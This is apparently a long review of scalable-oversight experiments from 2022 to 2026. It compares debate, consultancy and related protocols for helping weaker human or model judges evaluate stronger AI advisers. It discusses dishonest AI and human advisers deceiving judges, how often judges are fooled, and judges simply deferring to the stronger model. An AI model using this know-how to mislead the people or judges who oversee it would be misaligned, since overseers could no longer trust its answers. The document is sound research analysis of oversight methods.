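This guidance did not help. People who received it scored 73% and those who did not scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the first 67 participants, the guidance group did significantly worse. Among the remaining 39, who received clearer instructions and $15 for each correct answer, the two groups did not differ significantly.

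Online research also made people more confident in the model's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. One, struggling with a legal question, leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was right more often than not. The reanalysis suggested the same deference, but here people had little knowledge of their own to make up for the model's mistakes.

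Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show that the AI did harm, but those two scores do show that some people without expert training could answer most of these questions by searching the web.

### How far the null results go

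In the abstract of the 2026 conference version of *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues warn that the null results "say little" about the promise of scalable oversight more broadly. They tested only simple methods, not debate with several rounds, on questions with two possible answers, and their judges were not experts. The second experiment was designed to detect a difference of about eight percentage points, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

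They also give a version of the weak-model caveat. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Poor guidance is a good reason to discount the failure, and the evidence that the helper was weak comes from these expert ratings rather than from the failure itself.

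A stronger model might write better guidance, but its remaining mistakes would probably be harder to find. Anyone who expects the experiment to succeed with a newer model needs to explain why the better guidance would matter more than the harder-to-find mistakes.

The caveat applies at least as much to the 2022 success. That chatbot lacked knowledge that people had, read some passages carelessly and reasoned better when people led it through a problem. These weaknesses gave people something to add, so the experiment was likely to succeed whether or not chatting with a model would help anyone supervise a much more capable one. That puts it closer to Test B in the previous section, which even an unsound method can easily pass.

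This weakens the result as evidence for the method more than it weakens Bowman and colleagues' claims. Existing question sets can still be useful for studying oversight, as long as researchers choose questions people know little about and check whether people do better than they would by deferring to the model. They should also report how often people catch the model's mistakes, since an overall score can hide this.

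Some people who favour research on scalable oversight do apply the caveat to successful results. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, the writer considers most current language models fairly well aligned but is very worried about future ones. The writer argues that developers have not yet met the hard version of the oversight problem, because people can still check what current models do by reading their work. By that argument, a method that lets people correct a chatbot's mistakes today has not yet been tested under the conditions it is meant for.

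## Human debates that failed in 2022 and succeeded in 2023

In the same year as the chatbot experiment, researchers at New York University, including Bowman, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Two experiments failed, but a third, published in 2023, succeeded on questions from the same benchmark. People wrote all the arguments in the two failed experiments, so weak models could not have caused those failures.

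### Debates with one turn and two turns

The questions came from the QuALITY benchmark, whose passages are mostly science-fiction stories. According to *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (Bowman, 2022), a forum post about the first experiment, the group wanted people to answer hard questions about a text reliably without anyone spending the roughly 20 minutes needed to read it.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paired each correct answer with a tempting wrong one. They hired 14 freelance writers to read the stories and argue for one answer or the other in up to 500 characters, with one to three short quotations as evidence. Each time a judge chose the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned a bonus of 10 cents if it was correct or 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder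 to defend.

The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could search the story. They answered 63% to 70% of questions correctly with the story alone, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. They scored 72% to 74% with the quotations added, and 68% to 72% with the arguments as well.

Quotations and arguments together helped judges by one to five percentage points over the story alone. But quotations without arguments helped slightly more, so Parrish and colleagues reported a failure. Judges also responded to superficial features. Each extra quotation for an answer made them about four percentage points more likely to choose it, and longer arguments had a small advantage too.

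In the second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked ten freelance writers to rebut the arguments from the first. One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The correct answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a line about the masters wanting undamaged captives and claimed that bounty hunters typically demand this. The rebuttal was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

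This time the 16 judges were the better half of the 32 who had taken part in a pilot. They judged each question twice, before and after seeing the rebuttals, with up to five minutes each time. They could also abstain. One payment scheme made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure, and a stricter one raised that threshold to 75%. The results below are from the second judgements.

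| | Quotations only | Quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, milder scheme | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| Wrong, milder scheme | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| Abstained, milder scheme | 7.7% | 7.1% |
| Correct, stricter scheme | 66.7% | 64.7% |
| Wrong, stricter scheme | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| Abstained, stricter scheme | 19.6% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference under either scheme. Excluding abstentions, judges under the stricter scheme were right 83% of the time with or without arguments.

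### Other excuses for the failures

Bowman explains that the group hired people because language models of the time handled long texts poorly, and skilled human writers would show more clearly whether the research was promising. The group had therefore ruled out weak models as an explanation for the results before seeing them.

Weak human debaters might be a similar excuse for the failure. Parrish and colleagues checked for this by rating a sample of the arguments themselves, from 1 to 10, based on whether they could think of a better one. Arguments and rebuttals on both sides averaged above 7, and most rebuttals addressed the argument they were replying to. An experienced debater might have thought of better arguments, but there is little sign that careless writing caused the failure.

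The experiments' design is a better excuse. The case for debate depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute, but in the first experiment nobody refuted anything, because the two writers worked independently. In the second, the rebuttals answered arguments whose writers had not expected a reply. These writers had less reason to avoid lying than a debater who expects an opponent to check every claim.

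Debate was also less useful because the judges had access to the story. A judge who can search the text for "bounty hunters" doesn't need an opponent to point out that the story has none.

### What proponents said about the failures

Bowman called the first result a "very slight update" towards thinking that debate would be difficult to use in practice. This seems fair, since the experiment included no rebuttals. When asked where one-turn debate might still work, Bowman saw no reason for particular optimism. One-turn debate would need an extremely careful judge, while debates with more turns would probably require less care, especially if the judge could influence them.

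Paul Christiano, who had helped propose debate in 2018, went further in a reply to Bowman's post, writing that he strongly suspected debates with several turns could handle these questions. If they couldn't, he wrote, "it would be a pretty significant update about debate" or about the nature of human reasoning. He added that such debates might have to be pretty complicated, and that some other method might be easier.

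Beth Barnes, another debate researcher, was more doubtful. Barnes had tried debates about a short story and concluded that debate would not work reliably on questions about implied meaning. People often don't know which words gave them an impression, so they can't defend it. The evidence may also be spread over many quotations that each prove little. But Barnes guessed that the problem for Bowman's group was instead that its debates were too short.

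After the two-turn experiment failed, Bowman said in the same discussion that the group was "still broadly optimistic about debate, but not on this task" or with such limits on time and discussion.

The debates had two turns, which literally met Christiano's condition of more than one. But they were a poor test of what Christiano seems to have had in mind, because the original writers never answered the rebuttals and the judges could not ask questions. Bowman described the experiment as a quick way to probe whether fuller debates on this task would work. Its result turned out to be misleading, since fuller debates on the same benchmark worked the following year.

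Christiano's prediction was also hard to falsify. It didn't specify a number of turns, so a supporter could have responded to any failure by asking for a longer debate. If it had set a limit in advance, such as ten rounds between skilled debaters, it would have been clear when to make the significant update.

After the second failure, Bowman gave up on the task but not on the method. Bowman named particular faults in the experiment, and researchers could test whether they mattered by removing them. That makes this response different from the discounting that critics complain about, though it may look like it. Parrish and colleagues were, if anything, too hard on debate. They concluded in their abstract that it "is not a helpful format" for reading-comprehension questions, but they had tested only a short version.

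### The 2023 experiment

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. Participants took turns as debaters and judges. The judge saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Both debaters gave their opening speeches at the same time, then alternated. Each speech could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

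After each round, the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gives both answers 50% at the start and stops there scores −1. One who continues twice and ends at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25, but ending at 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.4. The formula rewards judges for reporting their real confidence and for stopping once another round is unlikely to help.

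Consultants had twice as much space per speech as debaters. A forum user asked why dishonest consultants didn't refuse to answer questions, since that should have left the judge guessing. Michael replied that the judge could see which answer the consultant was defending, so a refusal would have revealed that the consultant was lying.

The researchers also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants. People judged in every condition.

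| | Human debate | Human consultancy | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number judged | 154 | 96 | 87 | 76 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |
| Average rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average judge score | −0.89 | −1.24 | −1.20 | −1.16 |

Human debate beat human consultancy by about ten percentage points (p = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter. Some of the questions were ambiguous or wrongly marked, so Michael and colleagues estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored only about 92.5%. Debate therefore removed a little over half of consultancy's avoidable errors. In the other three conditions, the average judge would have scored higher by giving each answer 50% at the start and stopping there.

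Bowman had said it mattered whether debate "tends to fail gracefully", meaning it ends in a draw when it doesn't reach the right answer. The human debates here often didn't fail that way, since judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

Implied meaning, which Barnes had worried about, mattered less than expected. The researchers found that the correct answer depended on large inferences beyond the text in only about 4% of the mistaken debates.

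### Human and AI debaters

Michael and colleagues found no gain from AI debaters over AI consultants, but they had separate evidence that GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as human debaters, and 35% of the text it quoted in debates was repeated, compared with 3% for humans. Judges also rated it much worse than humans at engaging with its opponent's arguments.

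GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right more often when it lied (87%) than when it told the truth (74%), perhaps because its lies were easy to spot.

The null result was also very imprecise, as the table's figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 10. Even the difference between the gains from AI debate and human debate could be due to chance. So the AI experiment would have been weak evidence against debate even with a better debater.

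Michael and colleagues nevertheless argue from these results that accuracy rises in debate and falls in consultancy as debaters improve from GPT-4 to skilled people. Neither change is statistically significant by itself, and they acknowledge that GPT-4 may be a weak liar partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest.

An analysis of the judges' mistakes supports the trend. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. According to the abstract, greater skill should remove the first problem and make the second worse. These percentages come from only about 25 mistakes in each condition.

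More skill would also help the dishonest debater, as Michael and colleagues say later in the paper. They list as a limitation that judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed their best strategies. But the abstract mentions only the weakness that made debate look worse than it might be. This is a small example of the uneven weighting that critics describe, although the other weakness is disclosed in the body of the paper.

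### What changed between the experiments

Almost everything about the debates changed between 2022 and 2023. The accuracies below for the two-turn experiment come from the second judgements under the milder payment scheme and exclude abstentions.

| | One turn, 2022 | Two turns, 2022 | Open-ended, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Freelance writers | Mostly experienced debaters |
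| Length | One argument each | One argument and one rebuttal each | Until the judge stopped |
| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Judge's access to the story | 90 seconds | Five minutes per judgement | Quotations only |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 selected freelancers | The debaters and researchers |
| Baseline | Quotations without arguments | Quotations without arguments | Consultancy |
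| Accuracy with debate | 68–72% | 78% | 84% |
| Accuracy with baseline | 72–74% | 81% | 74% |

Michael and colleagues discuss the length of their debates, the judge's questions and the judge's access to the story as possible reasons the debates succeeded. They say judges in both earlier experiments had 90 seconds with the story, but judges in the two-turn experiment had five minutes. They also warn that accuracies are not comparable across the experiments. None of the three experiments varied these features one at a time, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

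The possibility of another round may have mattered more than the number of rounds. The 2023 debates averaged 2.7 rounds, not much longer than the two-turn debates of 2022, but a debater who lied in the second round could expect the opponent to expose the lie in the third. Judges who stopped early gave up this protection, and a quarter of the debates with a wrong verdict ended after a single round.

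The change of baseline makes the results harder to compare than any other change does. The 2022 experiment tested whether arguments help a judge who already has quotations chosen by both sides, while the 2023 experiment tested whether a second debater helps a judge who would otherwise hear from only one. A negative result in 2022 and a positive one in 2023 are therefore compatible.

Perhaps judges mainly need someone on each side to pick out the evidence, and the arguing adds little. The 2023 results fit this explanation fairly well. Human consultants revealed 5.8% of the story and debaters 3.5%, but a dishonest consultant could leave out the passage that settled the question. An experiment could test this by showing judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, as in 2022, while keeping the story hidden.

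### Was it a success?

When a forum user shared the 2023 paper, one commenter wrote before opening it that it seemed "strongly overdetermined" to present whatever it found as promising for debate. After seeing that it came from a university group, the commenter blamed academic incentives and suggested reading it as a negative result in disguise. After looking at the data, the commenter noted that only one accuracy comparison was significant, at p = 0.04, and wondered whether the researchers had corrected for running several tests. The commenter was glad that somebody had run the study but, despite not being optimistic about debate, had expected a larger effect.

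Someone else replied that some of the same researchers had already reported debate's failure in the titles of two papers. This is a good answer to the claim that the group would have presented any result as a success, but it doesn't show that the 2023 paper's interpretation of its data is fair. Bowman worked on all three papers, though the 2023 paper had different lead authors.

The criticism of the statistics is stronger. The published figures imply that judges got 130 of the 154 human debates right and 71 of the 96 human consultancies. One more mistake in the debates would have raised the p-value to about 0.06. Even the size of advantage that best fits the data makes the result only about eight times as probable as no advantage would.

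Michael replied that the team had cared most about the comparison between human debate and human consultancy, and had expected it to show a clear difference. A single comparison chosen in advance doesn't need a correction for multiple tests. But the team began collecting debates in February 2023 and didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June, so it can't have chosen this exact comparison before any data came in.

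The late start could also have favoured debate. When the team began holding regular feedback sessions, participants had plenty of experience with human debates but were still learning to handle consultancies. Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between judges, and the result remained just significant (p = 0.0487), but the adjustment doesn't remove any effect of having practised one protocol for longer.

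Michael also gave several reasons why the experiment could have failed even if debate is a good method. Simpler versions had failed before. Each debate took about two hours of people's time, so the sample was small. The judge's disadvantage was also small, because the judge only lacked knowledge of one short story. And a patient judge can often catch a lying consultant, so consultancy is a reasonably strong baseline. By this account, the experiment resembled Test A, which even a sound protocol will often fail.

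The point about sample size is right, because with this many debates and consultancies, a gap had to be about ten percentage points to reach significance. If the true gap was ten points, the experiment had roughly an even chance of detecting it, and if it was five points, about one chance in six. A null result would therefore have been weak evidence that there was no gap. The same calculation is also a reason for caution about the success, because if the true gap was five points, any significant result in debate's favour must have overstated it by a factor of two or more.

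The argument from the judge's small disadvantage is less convincing because it assumes that debate helps more as the knowledge gap grows, which is one of the main claims these experiments are meant to test.

Consultancy was also probably not a strong baseline. Judges were right about 60% of the time with dishonest human consultants and 74% of the time overall. Since consultants were dishonest half the time, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones, which is higher than the 84% they scored in debates. If those rates held, an adviser who told the truth more than about 86% of the time would have done better than debate. The experiment shows that an opponent helps when the adviser lies half the time, but it doesn't show that debate beats asking an expert in general.

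Michael's reply also contains some tension. If the team expected a clear difference, finding one should not have changed its views much, and finding none should have changed them more. A researcher can expect a real difference and still doubt that a small sample will reveal it. But the more a researcher stresses how confident the prediction was, the less the success looks like passing a hard test.

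Another co-author, posting as phone.spinning, argued that more careful judges could have avoided many of the mistakes in debates, but not those in consultancies. Michael and this co-author had judged 36 human debates between them without an error. The co-author guessed that careful judging would raise accuracy to at least 90%.

Those 36 verdicts suggest that skill matters, but both judges belonged to the research team and knew which protocol they were judging. The other judges were right in about 80% of debates, but we would need their accuracy in consultancies to know how much of the ten-point gap remains without the two researchers. Those two also did worse in the other conditions than in human debates.

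The experiment succeeded by the standard its researchers had set, and the critic was wrong to read it as a disguised failure. It is modest evidence that an opponent helps a judge deal with a skilled liar, and weaker evidence that debate will work on systems that surpass experts. The statistical doubt has since shrunk, because *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* found that debate between AI advisers improved people's accuracy by 4% to 10% over consultancy on claims about COVID-19 and climate change.

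## AI debates whose failures were blamed on weak models, then rerun with stronger ones

Weak models might explain the null result that Michael and colleagues got with GPT-4 debaters in 2023, but they could not explain the debates that failed in 2022, because those debaters were human. A few months after the GPT-4 result, another group reported a clear success with AI debaters on the same benchmark.

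### A success with a hidden text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues gave two copies of a language model a science-fiction story from QuALITY and had them argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge never saw the story, but debaters could quote from it, and software showed the judge which quotations were genuine. After three rounds, the judge chose an answer.

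In the main experiment, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a copy of the model that had not read the story picked the most persuasive one. The 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | Not tested |

Khan and colleagues also compared debaters of different strengths. A model judge became more accurate as debaters got better at persuading it, but less accurate as consultants did. Debate needs the first trend if it is to keep working on stronger systems.

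GPT-4 was probably strong enough already in 2023, and that year's null result may have come from the experiment's prompts or its small sample. Khan and colleagues ran several smaller trials with human judges before their main one. The earliest used GPT-4, without picking the best of several arguments. Debate beat consultancy in that trial and in every later one that compared the two. Debater strength did matter among weaker models. When Khan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1 as debaters, human judges were less accurate than in any of the trials with GPT-4 models.

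The arguments may have contributed little. The model judge was much more accurate when it saw only the debaters' quotations than when it also saw their arguments, because the arguments gave the dishonest debater more ways to mislead. Parrish and colleagues found a weaker version of this effect in 2022 with judges who could search the story. Khan and colleagues still kept the arguments because people find them more natural to read and because they are closer to how people use language models.

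### The failures in the appendix

The same team had tried debate on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. These attempts failed, and an appendix to the paper describes them.

In one set of tests, GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten benchmarks, including MMLU. Debate did worse than asking GPT-4 for the answer directly, or asking it to reason step by step, on every benchmark except TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. GPT-4 already scored above 70% on its own, so the team wondered whether the questions were too easy and moved to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. On GPQA, the debaters seemed to know too little to build a persuasive case.

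In another test, GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged, but Claude 2 did no better on MMLU than alone. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and recommended repeating the test with the next generation of models, especially on GPQA.

On MMLU and a set of mathematics questions, debaters who had to defend a wrong answer also often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own case. The team blamed RLHF, which rewards honesty, and could not fix the problem by changing the prompts. The problem did not arise on QuALITY, because a long story usually contains some quotation that makes a wrong answer look plausible.

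This last explanation is a good reason to distrust debates on those benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why they failed. A debater who concedes gives the judge the right answer, and Khan and colleagues themselves warn that this inflates accuracy. If debate still did worse than asking the model directly, it would have done even worse without the concessions. Researchers who later cite this problem as a limitation should therefore count it mainly against successes.

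The other explanations are more plausible. Debate can't help much on questions the judge already finds easy, or on questions that are too hard for the debaters as well. That leaves questions that are hard for the judge but manageable for the debaters, which are also the ones where scalable oversight would be useful.

### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, liked the paper but thought its abstract overstated the finding. At the time, the abstract said debate consistently helps both models and people answer questions. He wanted it to say that this held on the QuALITY benchmark, with debaters who knew more than otherwise similar judges, and he wished the main text mentioned the negative results. A co-author agreed that QuALITY was a narrow test and promised more caveats. The published abstract limits the claim to QuALITY.

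In the same comment, after arguing that debate's success counted for less than the abstract implied, Greenblatt wrote that its failure without a hidden passage was probably due to "not having smart enough AIs". Read alone, that explanation looks like the uneven weighting that critics complain about, but discounting the success as well suggests that Greenblatt wasn't trying to protect debate from bad news.

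The co-author's reply is a clearer example of discounting a failure. Greenblatt had asked what would happen if skilled people debated before a GPT-4 judge. The co-author expected them to try strange adversarial tactics, and would not be surprised if these broke the link between persuasiveness and accuracy. The co-author wrote that this would not be "a big update against debate", because current models are far more vulnerable to odd attacks than people are. At least the co-author said so before the experiment. Anyone who holds this view should also be impressed if a model judge withstands such tactics.

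### Debate without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues had mostly tested judges who did not have access to a relevant text. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps judges who lack ability. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three hid an article from the judge, five covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science with nothing hidden, and one used images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and four models were each tested as judge.

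Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but Kenton and colleagues didn't make much of this because ordinary consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. They wanted to know whether judges did better with debate than alone. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

With nothing hidden, the results on the text tasks depended on the judge:

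| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the two middle rows. They thought Gemma 7B was too weak to show anything useful, and a judge identical to the debaters has no gap to close. Both exclusions are reasonable. Gemma 7B was consistently the worst judge, so there is evidence that it was weak apart from debate's failure. But the exclusions also remove the two rows with the worst results for debate, leaving one modest success and one null result. Kenton and colleagues describe this as little or no benefit, which seems right.

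They "remain optimistic about the prospects for debate" for two reasons. They had not yet tested debate as a training method, and they suspected that models are unfamiliar with judging debates because developers tune them to answer questions rather than to judge arguments. The second reason is a version of the weak-model caveat that applies only to the judge. It could be tested by training judges on debates and seeing whether the results improve.

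Kenton and colleagues did count two results as mildly negative signs for debate. Judges did not become noticeably more accurate when debaters chose the best of four arguments, or when debates ran for three rounds instead of one. Stronger debaters made judges slightly more accurate, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found, and there was little trend on text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judges.

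Open consultancy, where the adviser chooses its own answer, was a harder baseline for debate to beat. Fabien Roger, who had proposed it, pointed out in a forum reply that weak judges would have done better by trusting the consultant. That prompted the team to look for a bug, and they found that their code had used the weak judge's answers, rather than the consultant's, to decide which side the consultant would take. They published the correction, which hurt the case for debate because open consultancy then gave weak judges higher accuracy than open debate.

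Open consultancy did well because the consultant usually picked the correct answer, doing so on 88% of questions with a hidden article and 84% of the other text questions. When the consultant was wrong, judges tended to believe it anyway. In open debate, judges caught many more of these mistakes but also rejected more correct answers. The better protocol therefore depends on how often the adviser is wrong and how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

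One blogger concluded more harshly that the results showed how extraordinarily hard it is to get a judge to do better than trusting the stronger model, and that trust fails badly when the model is working against you. One of the researchers replied that this was "probably too strong a claim", since the results were mixed and came only from prompted models. The researcher added that debate should in theory beat trust even when the stronger model is honest, because an honest model still makes mistakes.

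### What the explanation predicts

If weak models caused these failures, the failures should fade as models improve. The prediction depends on which model was too weak.

If weak debaters caused the failures, stronger debaters should help the same judge more. If a weak judge caused them, a stronger judge should gain more from the same debates. But if debate only works when it gives the judge information it cannot get any other way, neither change should matter much, and debate should keep failing whenever nothing is hidden from the judge.

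Rising scores by themselves would not confirm any of this, because a newer judge will answer more questions correctly with or without a debate. Debate has to be compared with the judge alone, or with some other way of using the same advisers. Three studies from 2026 allow at least part of this comparison. Like the 2024 studies, they prompted models to debate but did not train them to.

### A critic for code and logic puzzles

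Elasky and colleagues returned to tasks where no information is hidden from the judge. One model, the proposer, wrote a solution to a programming problem or to a grid puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A critic then said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Neither debater had to defend an answer it considered wrong, so this design removes the problem of debaters giving up.

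The judges' scores are macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that agrees with everything scores badly. The gains below are relative to open consultancy.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7 to 14 points |
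| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 points, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | None |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 points |

The range in the first row comes from using two different prompts for the judge. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have accepted.

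Debate helped in the three most capable pairings, as the weak-model explanation predicts. But a gap in ability alone doesn't explain the pattern, because debate did nothing for Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, the code pairing with the widest gap in solving ability. Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said.

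A review of the debate transcripts found that judges in the successful pairings did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, it did so in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It seems to have summarised the critic's opinion instead. Both conditions held or failed together in all five pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

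This is progress on a setting where debate had mostly failed in 2024, but it is also consistent with the blogger's complaint. In every pairing where debate helped, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so copying the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The checking might protect the judge from a dishonest critic, but these critics had no incentive to lie.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and a single message from the critic produced the whole gain. The experiment therefore supports giving a judge a second opinion, but it provides little evidence on whether lies are harder to defend than to refute.

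### Claude Opus 4.5 before human and model judges

Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote one true and one false statement for each of 100 subtopics. Judges chose between the statements, read a debate of three short turns per side, and chose again.

People who judged debates went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while a separate group who read a consultancy went from 51% to 49%. The percentages imply that 38 of 92 debate judges were right beforehand and 53 afterwards, which is not far above the 46 expected from guessing. Another 127 people read debates before discussing them in groups, and they improved from 52% to 63% before any discussion. That change was not significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two debate groups together went from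 47% to 61%, which is well above guessing. So the improvement looks real, though about four in ten people still chose the false statement.

Model judges were less consistent. These are the results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
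| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Below 0.01 |

Only the two newest judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, improved. All three small open models that Carro and colleagues tested got worse, and Gemma-3-4B fell to the level of guessing. This fits the idea that debate needs a judge above some threshold of ability, but the evidence is only suggestive because just two of the changes in the table are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 lost about as much accuracy with a single consultant (84% to 77%) as it did with debate, so its problem may not be specific to debate.

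Carro and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based on a pattern in Kenton and colleagues' results, which is that debate works best when the gap in capability between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit, and the small models too far below it to follow the arguments. They call this explanation tentative, and the other results don't fit it easily. GPT-5.2 is at least as capable as Claude Sonnet 4, so it should be at least as close to the debater, yet it improved. People improved too, although Carro and colleagues presume that their gap is the largest.

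This kind of explanation can also explain almost any failure, because the gap in ability between debaters and judge can be called too small when the judge is strong and too large when the judge is weak. In 2024 Khan and colleagues blamed a judge that was too weak, and in 2026 Carro and colleagues listed judges that may be too strong among their limitations. Both could be right about their own experiments. But the explanation can predict results only if researchers measure the gap before the debate and say which range should work. Elasky and colleagues come closest to this, because they measure the critic and the judge separately and suggest doing so before using debate.

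A simpler explanation is that the judges differed in what they already knew. The commercial models started at 85% or higher, probably because the facts were in their training data, so the debate could add little and had many chances to mislead them. The human judges didn't know the facts. Carro and colleagues also suggest this explanation, writing that debate may help most when it gives the judge information rather than when it has to change the judge's mind.

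*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a similar risk for model judges, whose accuracy rose when a consultant argued for the truth and fell sharply when a consultant argued for a falsehood. Debate kept their accuracy steadier, especially for the small model Qwen-2.5-7B. This is useful when nobody knows whether an adviser is honest, but it is a smaller benefit than the large gains Khan and colleagues found.

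### Questions on which experts disagree

Khan and colleagues had named GPQA as the benchmark to retry with better models. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested better models on GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions. They kept only questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model defended its own original answer, so again neither began by arguing for an answer it had not chosen. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

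The researchers compared debate with disagreement resolution, a collaborative protocol they devised in which the two advisers look for the exact point on which they differ and may change their minds. Another baseline, double consultancy, shows the judge separate arguments from each adviser, with no exchange between them.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
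| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always trusting the better adviser of each pair | 64.6% |

Comparing debate with the judge alone makes debate look more useful than it was. On every question, exactly one of the two advisers was right, so a judge who picked one of their answers at random would score 50%. On average, debate helped these judges no more than a shortlist of the two answers would have. It beat double consultancy in only four of the twelve combinations of judge, advisers and benchmark.

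The GPQA results are a little better. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, debate scored 64% with one pair of advisers and 69% with the other, both about three points above double consultancy. With Gemma-3-4B as judge, it scored 50% and 47%. When Jiang and colleagues tried stronger judges with one pair of advisers, debate overtook their own protocol by about three points. Debate on GPQA has therefore partly worked with better models, as hoped, but only with judges that can follow the argument, and its gain over double consultancy is small.

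Disagreement resolution has a different weakness, which is that the judge did very little judging. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers are generally honest, and they acknowledge that two advisers can agree on a wrong answer. Their protocol may be a good way to get better answers from cooperative models, but using it for oversight comes close to trusting those models. Someone who knew which adviser was better could have scored higher by trusting that one alone.

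### Weak debaters, weak judges or the wrong tasks

Some of the failures have faded, though not always for the predicted reason.

| Earlier failure | Later result |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 debates on QuALITY no better than consultancy (2023) | Reversed within months, at first with much the same model |
| Little or no gain on code and logic with nothing hidden (2024) | Clear gains in three of five pairings |
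| No gain for a weaker model judge on factual questions (2024) | One significant gain, several null results and some losses |
| No help on GPQA (2024) | Small gain with one weak judge, none with another |
| Extra rounds don't help model judges (2024) | Still true in 2026 |

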